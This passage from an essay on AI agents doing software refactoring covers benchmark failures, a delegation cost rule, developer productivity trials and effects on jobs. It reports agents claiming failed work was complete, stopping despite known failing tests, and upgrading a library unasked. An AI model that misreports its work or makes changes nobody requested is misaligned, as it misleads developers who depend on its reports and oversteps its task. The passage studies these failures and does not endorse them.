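| Replacing `interface{}` with `any` in gqlgen | No | Yes | Yes | GPT-5.2 satisfied every rule |
| Speeding up about 50 lines of code in place | Yes | No | Yes | 8% of attempts succeeded |
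| Rewriting a C library in Rust | Yes | Yes | Yes | No attempt succeeded |
| Reorganising Mockito from a short request | Partly | Yes | No | GPT-5.2 satisfied no rules |

No single explanation fits all four rows. Size can't explain why agents managed 231 files of gqlgen but failed to speed up 50 lines of code. How well the tasks were specified can't explain the failures in the second and third rows. Complexity fits the first three rows well but not Mockito, where the agents never attempted the difficult part.

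#### Complexity

A result from theoretical computer science shows that complexity alone doesn't put a task out of a model's reach. The problem 3-SAT asks whether any choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). It also provided a proof in Lean, so a computer could check every step.

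Few programming tasks need an idea that difficult. But the hypothesis was stated precisely, and the proof checker left no doubt about whether the argument was correct. Software rarely has such a precise specification or such a conclusive check. One success also doesn't establish a failure rate, because it doesn't show how many other hard problems the same system tried and failed to solve.

Different agents also fail different tasks. On TensorBench, the Claude agent completed 51 tasks that the GPT-5.5 agent failed, and the GPT-5.5 agent completed 39 that the Claude agent failed. Both failed only 31 tasks. Their results matched barely more often than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.05). If the complexity of a task largely decided the outcome, the two agents should have failed many more of the same tasks. Each agent had only one attempt per task, so luck accounts for some of the difference. But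 the 31 shared failures included many changes to the compiler's core design, as the complexity explanation predicts.

#### Size

Agents left edits unfinished on ProMax, and Shayanfar and colleagues found a link between scattered changes and failure. Both findings support the size explanation. The relevant measure of size seems to be the number of different edits, because agents often handle hundreds of identical edits well.

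In Multi-step SWE, most attempts at long tasks went wrong near the start, so a gradual build-up of small errors doesn't fully explain the failures. On average, 35 percent of attempts had passed every step so far during the first fifth of a task, compared with 9 percent during the last fifth. Agents also struggled to recover from early mistakes. They passed 70 percent of steps that followed a success and 14 percent of those that followed a failure. Some of that gap may exist because certain tasks are hard throughout. Zeng and colleagues plan to start agents from a correct solution at each step, which would show how much earlier mistakes affect later steps.

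#### Specification and checking

Of the three explanations, specification has the clearest evidence. When Thillen and colleagues replaced detailed instructions with a short request, GPT-5.2's score fell from 69.6 to 7.9 percent, although the complexity and size of the developers' changes stayed the same. GPT-5.2 may have lost some of those points for reasonable refactorings that differed from the developers' own. OpenAI's audits found a similar problem with bug fixes and new features, where an agent can fail because it chose a sensible name that the tests don't expect.

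Clear instructions aren't enough if the agent checks its work badly. Multi-step SWE gives agents detailed specifications, and for six of the nine models, the typical failed step ended with more than an hour left. In 52 percent of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26 percent, it listed failing tests or missing features but stopped anyway.

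Many agents tested their code only against their own understanding of the task. Fable 5.1 wrote a web page layout program that passed every test it could see but miscalculated the size of floats, which are elements, such as pictures, that text wraps around. Two of the visible tests covered floats, compared with 22 of the hidden ones. On a task involving TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, Opus 5.5 found and built an independent set of tests in one successful run, then fixed the bugs it exposed. In a failed run, Gemini tested its code against only one other program.

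Desai and colleagues report something similar for SWE-Marathon. They had GPT-5.5 examine 526 failed attempts, and in 524 it found weak testing that had probably let the fault go undetected. Better tests might not have made all 524 succeed. An agent that learns its C compiler is wrong still has to work out how to fix it, and 31 percent of the failed attempts ran out of time.

Refactoring has an advantage over most new features because the old program shows what the new one should do. In one migration on Multi-step SWE, two agents upgraded a Java library called Guice without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. One compared the new version with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade. The other, running GPT-6 Astra, didn't make the comparison and failed.

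## Dividing the work between developers and models

Benchmarks measure how often agents succeed. To decide which jobs to hand over, a team also needs to know how much time its developers spend explaining each job, checking the result and repairing it. An agent that fails half the time can be worth using if its failures are obvious, but even one that rarely fails may not be if somebody has to read every line to find the mistakes.

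### Routine and non-routine tasks

Economists often study what machines can take over by dividing jobs into tasks. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Watching the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine, as is much of what bookkeepers and telephone operators used to do. A task is non-routine if people don't understand its rules well enough to program them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this kind of knowledge in 1966, writing that "we can know more than we can tell." Two of the paper's examples are driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque, which most adults can do but can't explain in enough detail for a programmer.

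The paper turns this into a simple model of the economy, in which output, Q, is

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Here R is routine labour, N is non-routine labour, C is computer capital, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The model adds R and C because computers can do the same work as routine labour, so cheaper computers lower routine workers' wages. Non-routine labour multiplies the contribution of R and C, so it becomes more valuable as routine work becomes plentiful. If β is 0.5 and N stays the same, quadrupling the total of R and C doubles both output and the amount that an extra hour of non-routine work adds to it.

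American data from 1960 to 1998 fit this fairly well. From the 1970s on, workers did less routine work and more work that involved analysis or dealing with other people, mainly in industries that were computerising quickly. The shift was small in the 1960s, before computers were common at work.

Refactoring engines and codemods fit the theory too. The editor updates every reference to a renamed function because that work is routine, while the developer chooses the new name because that isn't. Language models don't fit the theory, because they learn from examples. Nobody has written down complete rules for recognising that a method belongs in another class, yet a model can often suggest a sensible destination. Autor and colleagues mention pattern-recognition software only in a footnote, where they describe it as a technology that had so far played little part in the computer revolution.

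Models are less predictable than the computers in the theory, which follow stored instructions that specify in advance what to do in every case. Checking a codemod takes little longer for 900 edits than for 90, but when a model makes the edits itself, the checking grows with their number. With a model, being able to check the result easily is often more important than being able to write the rule down, which the old theory required.

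Teams can change which tasks a model can handle by preparing the work. Autor and colleagues cite AI pioneer Herbert Simon's observation that a controlled environment can substitute for flexibility. A factory robot doesn't need good vision if every car stops in exactly the same place. Bun's test suite similarly helped the agents that rewrote the program in Rust, because it would usually catch their mistakes.

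### When delegating saves time

A rough rule can show how these costs trade off. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. For n similar edits, a developer should delegate when

s/n + v + (1 − q)r < h

The left side is the developer's average time per edit when a model does the job. It includes a share of the time spent specifying the job (s), the time to check one edit (v), and the time to repair a failure (r) multiplied by the failure rate. The success rate is q, and h is the time to make one edit by hand.

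| | 300 similar edits | One difficult redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the job (s) | 60 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Check one edit (v) | 0.3 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Success rate (q) | 97% | 50% |
| Repair one failure (r) | 5 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Make one edit by hand (h) | 2 minutes | 480 minutes |
| Total with a model | 195 minutes | 480 minutes |
| Total by hand | 600 minutes | 480 minutes |

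Each of the 300 edits takes 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.65 minutes of the developer's time, so the job takes 195 minutes instead of 600. Delegating the redesign saves the developer no time, because it takes 180 + 150 + 150 = 480 minutes with or without the model.

For the repetitive job, the model's success rate could fall from 97 to 70 percent before delegation stopped saving time. Slow checking would erase the savings much more easily. If the developer had to study each edit for two minutes because no test covered it, the job would take 705 minutes, longer than doing it by hand. With 38 or fewer edits, delegation would save too little time to make up for the hour spent writing the specification.

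Even if the model never failed at the redesign, the developer would still have 330 minutes of work, because they would have to explain the new design and confirm that the model produced it. Cutting the checking time from 150 minutes to 60 would bring the total down to 390 minutes, as would raising the success rate from 50 to 80 percent. A team that can't improve the model can still reduce checking time by writing better tests.

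The rule assumes that checking catches every failure, but some errors usually survive in a large change. It also assumes that edits by hand are always right, which biases the comparison toward manual work. Other people's time is left out as well. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of code review by agents, cites about 60 minutes of active work to get one change at Google from submission through review and into the code. Suppose the 300 edits go out as five changes, each needing an hour of this work. The totals become 495 minutes with a model and 900 by hand. The model still saves 405 minutes, but the saving falls from about 68 percent of the total to 45 percent. As in Amdahl's law, the work that the model doesn't speed up limits the percentage saved.

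### Trials of developers with and without AI

The most quoted figure on AI and programming comes from an early trial of GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested code as a developer typed. GitHub's own researchers had 95 developers build a small web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot finished 55.8 percent faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, points out that this widely quoted figure comes from a single two-hour exercise.

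A much larger field experiment, by Cui and colleagues, covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports an average productivity gain of 26 percent, mostly among junior developers. Senior developers who knew their code well sped up little, if at all.

The drop from the first result to the second is larger than *Vibe Coding* suggests when it describes the second as roughly half of the first. Developers in the first experiment took 55.8 percent less time, so they worked about 2.3 times as fast, while those in the second completed 26 percent more work, so they worked about 1.26 times as fast. The tasks were also very different. The first experiment measured writing a small server from scratch, and the second measured ordinary work in a company's existing code, which is where developers refactor.

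In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced developers working on code they knew, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 16 developers used Cursor in the trial, which covered 246 tasks from several large projects. They estimated that Cursor had made them 20 percent more productive, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

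The delegation rule suggests one way this could happen. A developer who has maintained a project for years can make many changes quickly, so h is small, but explaining the task to a model and reading its answer still take time. Developers' own impressions of their speed are less reliable than timing them, which is a reason to be wary of companies' estimates of the savings from their migrations.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, after agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become popular. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

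| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no speedup. But the estimates are probably too low, because the people and tasks that would have shown the biggest savings tended to drop out. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, in case they were assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI.

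An experiment can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, eight of them take eight hours each and the other two take one hour each. The true saving is 34 percent, from 100 hours to 66. If the developer keeps the two one-hour tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 20 percent.

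Agents also make time harder to measure. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran and weren't sure how many hours to record. Logs of agents' sessions could help, but they also have limitations. METR estimated the working time of seven of its technical staff from the messages they typed in a month of Claude Code sessions. But an agent can start other agents, and the messages it writes to them may look like a person's. A spot check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no obvious mix-ups. The analysis also left out everything the staff did with other AI tools.

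Becker and colleagues believe that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but call their data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. That seems right. The second trial is a reason to stop quoting the 19 percent slowdown for current tools, but it doesn't give a reliable figure to replace it.

In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) observed regular users of copilots, which complete code or answer questions, as they worked with both a copilot and an agent. The agent reduced the effort that tasks took and helped with some that participants might not have finished otherwise, but participants didn't always understand what it had done. That is a particular problem in refactoring, where understanding the code is a large part of the purpose.

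The newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), used a task closer to refactoring. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Because everyone had the same task, participants' choices about what to submit couldn't affect the results. But this was a pilot, and both groups had AI, so it shows how much a better model helped, not how much AI helps compared with none.

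None of these results separates refactoring from other work. Peng and colleagues tested new code in the first Copilot trial, while the company experiment and both METR trials combine whatever tasks developers were doing. The *Echoes of AI* trial has the same limit. Participants with an assistant finished its first phase in a median of 30.7 percent less time, and Borg (2025) estimates a saving of 55.9 percent for those who were already habitual AI users. The trial took place in late 2024, before agents were widely used.

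Combining the studies doesn't solve the problem either. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed research on AI assistants and productivity and counted 187 different measures, of which a typical study used five. One study may count finished tasks, while another measures completion time or self-reported productivity. They conclude that assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting. A trial designed for refactoring could randomise two kinds of job, such as a rename across 40 files and the redesign of a module, and record the time spent on instructions, checking and repair separately. Researchers could then put measured values into the delegation rule.

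### What developers hand over

In JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), part of the company's yearly survey, developers said they want to delegate mundane tasks to AI and stay in control of creative and complex ones. This preference resembles the common claim about mechanical work.

Refactoring can fall on either side of that line. The developers Bellur and colleagues surveyed were keen to automate coordinated renames. The reorganisation of Mockito's packages also involved renaming, but few people would call it mundane.

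DX's *The AI-native developer* summarises a study in which researchers surveyed more than 1,300 developers and interviewed 22 who were fluent with AI. The researchers rated everyday tasks on how much developers value them, identify with them, feel accountable for them and find them demanding. Coding, debugging, testing and system design scored high on all four. Developers have reason to want help with such demanding work, but also to stay in charge of it because they identify with it and feel accountable for it. A developer might therefore want an agent's help with a refactoring and still be unwilling to let it decide the design.

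People's estimates of how much they gain from AI have risen quickly. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. These are impressions, and METR's first trial showed how wrong impressions can be. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about that trial. A brief look at respondents' public work also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

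Records of developers' activity avoid this problem but raise others. Tang, Zhao and Karahanna (2026), in *More Than Productivity?*, followed 2,305 GitHub developers for 33 weeks around the launch of Copilot's coding agent in May 2025. Those who delegated to the agent tried new things more ("exploration" in management research) and improved what already existed no less ("exploitation"). They also took on more senior roles in projects, moving from implementing decisions towards making them.

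This fits the hopeful view that agents free people for harder work. But the developers who took up a new agent in its first weeks weren't chosen at random, and some may already have been moving into leading roles. Their work on existing things also didn't fall, so there is no sign that they handed over the upkeep of old code and spent their time on new ideas.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026), presented at the software-engineering conference ESEM, looks for signs that developers get lazy once their projects adopt agents. It uses 11 measures to compare the behaviour of 669 developers in 103 projects before and after adoption, with 228 developers in projects without agents as a control group.

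Coding effort stayed about the same. Pull request descriptions became 76.8 percent longer, and all three measures of testing improved a little. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but this also happened in the control group, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in software development rather than the agents.

Longer descriptions and extra tests don't necessarily reflect more effort, because a model can easily generate both. Developers in the control group could also have used AI assistants on their own computers without leaving any trace in the project. If so, AI may still partly explain why reviews became more lenient everywhere. The study uses the AIDev dataset, which ends in August 2025, so for many projects it covers only the first months of working with agents.

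That leniency is a concern for refactoring because faster review lowers v in the delegation rule, which makes delegation look more attractive. If reviewers are faster only because they look less carefully, they will miss more errors, and the rule leaves out the harm those errors cause.

By October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, Decrypt reported that month in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise concludes that some components of AI research are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

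The 88 percent could include anything from a single correction to a day of joint work, so it doesn't measure how much labour people contributed. Mass renames might fall mostly into the other 12 percent and redesigns almost never, but the figure doesn't separate types of code change.

Outside such companies, agents' direct share of the work was still small at the start of 2026. Becker and colleagues put the share of GitHub commits written by Claude Code at about 4 percent. This figure excludes commits by other agents and code that developers generated with a model but committed under their own names.

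### Skills and jobs

People disagree about how this division of labour will affect programmers. Optimists expect models to take over the tedious work and leave people the interesting part. The 2003 theory supports this view, since cheaper routine work makes non-routine work more valuable. Autor and colleagues quote the management writer Peter Drucker, who predicted in 1954 that automation would require "tremendous numbers of highly skilled and highly trained men" to plan, design and maintain the new machines. They estimate that the change in tasks can account for 60 percent of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

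That history is a weaker guide to language models. Skilled workers gained because computers couldn't do their non-routine work. A model that suggests where a method belongs already does some of that work, and the theory gives no reason to think that the rest will always be enough to keep everyone employed. For refactoring, the optimistic view depends on models staying worse at choosing a design than at implementing one. That was true of the models in *CodeTaste*, but they are now about a year old.

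The pessimistic view is that if agents do all the small refactorings, junior developers may never learn to spot mistakes in the agents' work. A junior developer who breaks the discount while extracting it from `invoice_total` by hand learns something about local variables that is hard to forget. Small refactorings are also a relatively safe way to get to know an unfamiliar codebase, because developers can check their results against the old program's.

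Junior developers gained the most in the Copilot experiments, but the experiments measured output rather than learning. A beginner can finish more tasks while understanding less about each one. It is reasonable to worry that juniors who rely on these tools will learn less, but the evidence here neither supports nor refutes this, because none of the trials above followed junior developers long enough to see whether they became good senior ones.

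It also matters which skills people would lose. Editors have long been able to rename a function everywhere, so a developer loses little by never having done it by hand with a text search. But whoever approves an agent's plan to merge two similar pieces of code needs to be able to recognise when they exist for different reasons. A team could keep giving juniors some refactorings that require this judgement, even when an agent would be quicker. The delegation rule would count this as a loss because it doesn't include what a developer learns.

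A less dramatic view is that the labour mostly moves to review, which is consistent with the delegation rule. As models improve and instructions get reused, specification and repair take less time, but checking each edit still takes time v. At 0.3 minutes each, 300 edits take an hour and a half to check and 3,000 take 15 hours. Bloomberg's undecided pull requests and Google's weekly cap on generated changes show that reviewers' time can already be the limit.

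This strain also shows up outside migrations. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports on studies in which developers using AI released more software but also worked longer hours and fixed more problems after release. *Vibe Coding* notes that by 2024, when most people in the industry expected AI to make individuals more productive, organisations were delivering software more slowly and less reliably. Many things could have caused that, but we would expect it if developers wrote code faster without reviewing it any faster.

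Some organisations have responded by having agents review code too. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* examines 54,713 review comments that Copilot, Cursor and Codex left in 341 Python projects. An agent can check with little effort whether a refactoring missed a call or left an old import behind. It helps less when it tends to miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the code, and the team still needs somebody to take responsibility for the result.

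The number of developers needed for refactoring will depend partly on how much of it teams want. In the example of 300 edits, a model cut the developer's time to about a third. At that rate, teams would spend more hours on refactoring than before only if they did more than about three times as much of it. That is plausible, because many teams put up with awkward code for years when nobody has time to fix it.
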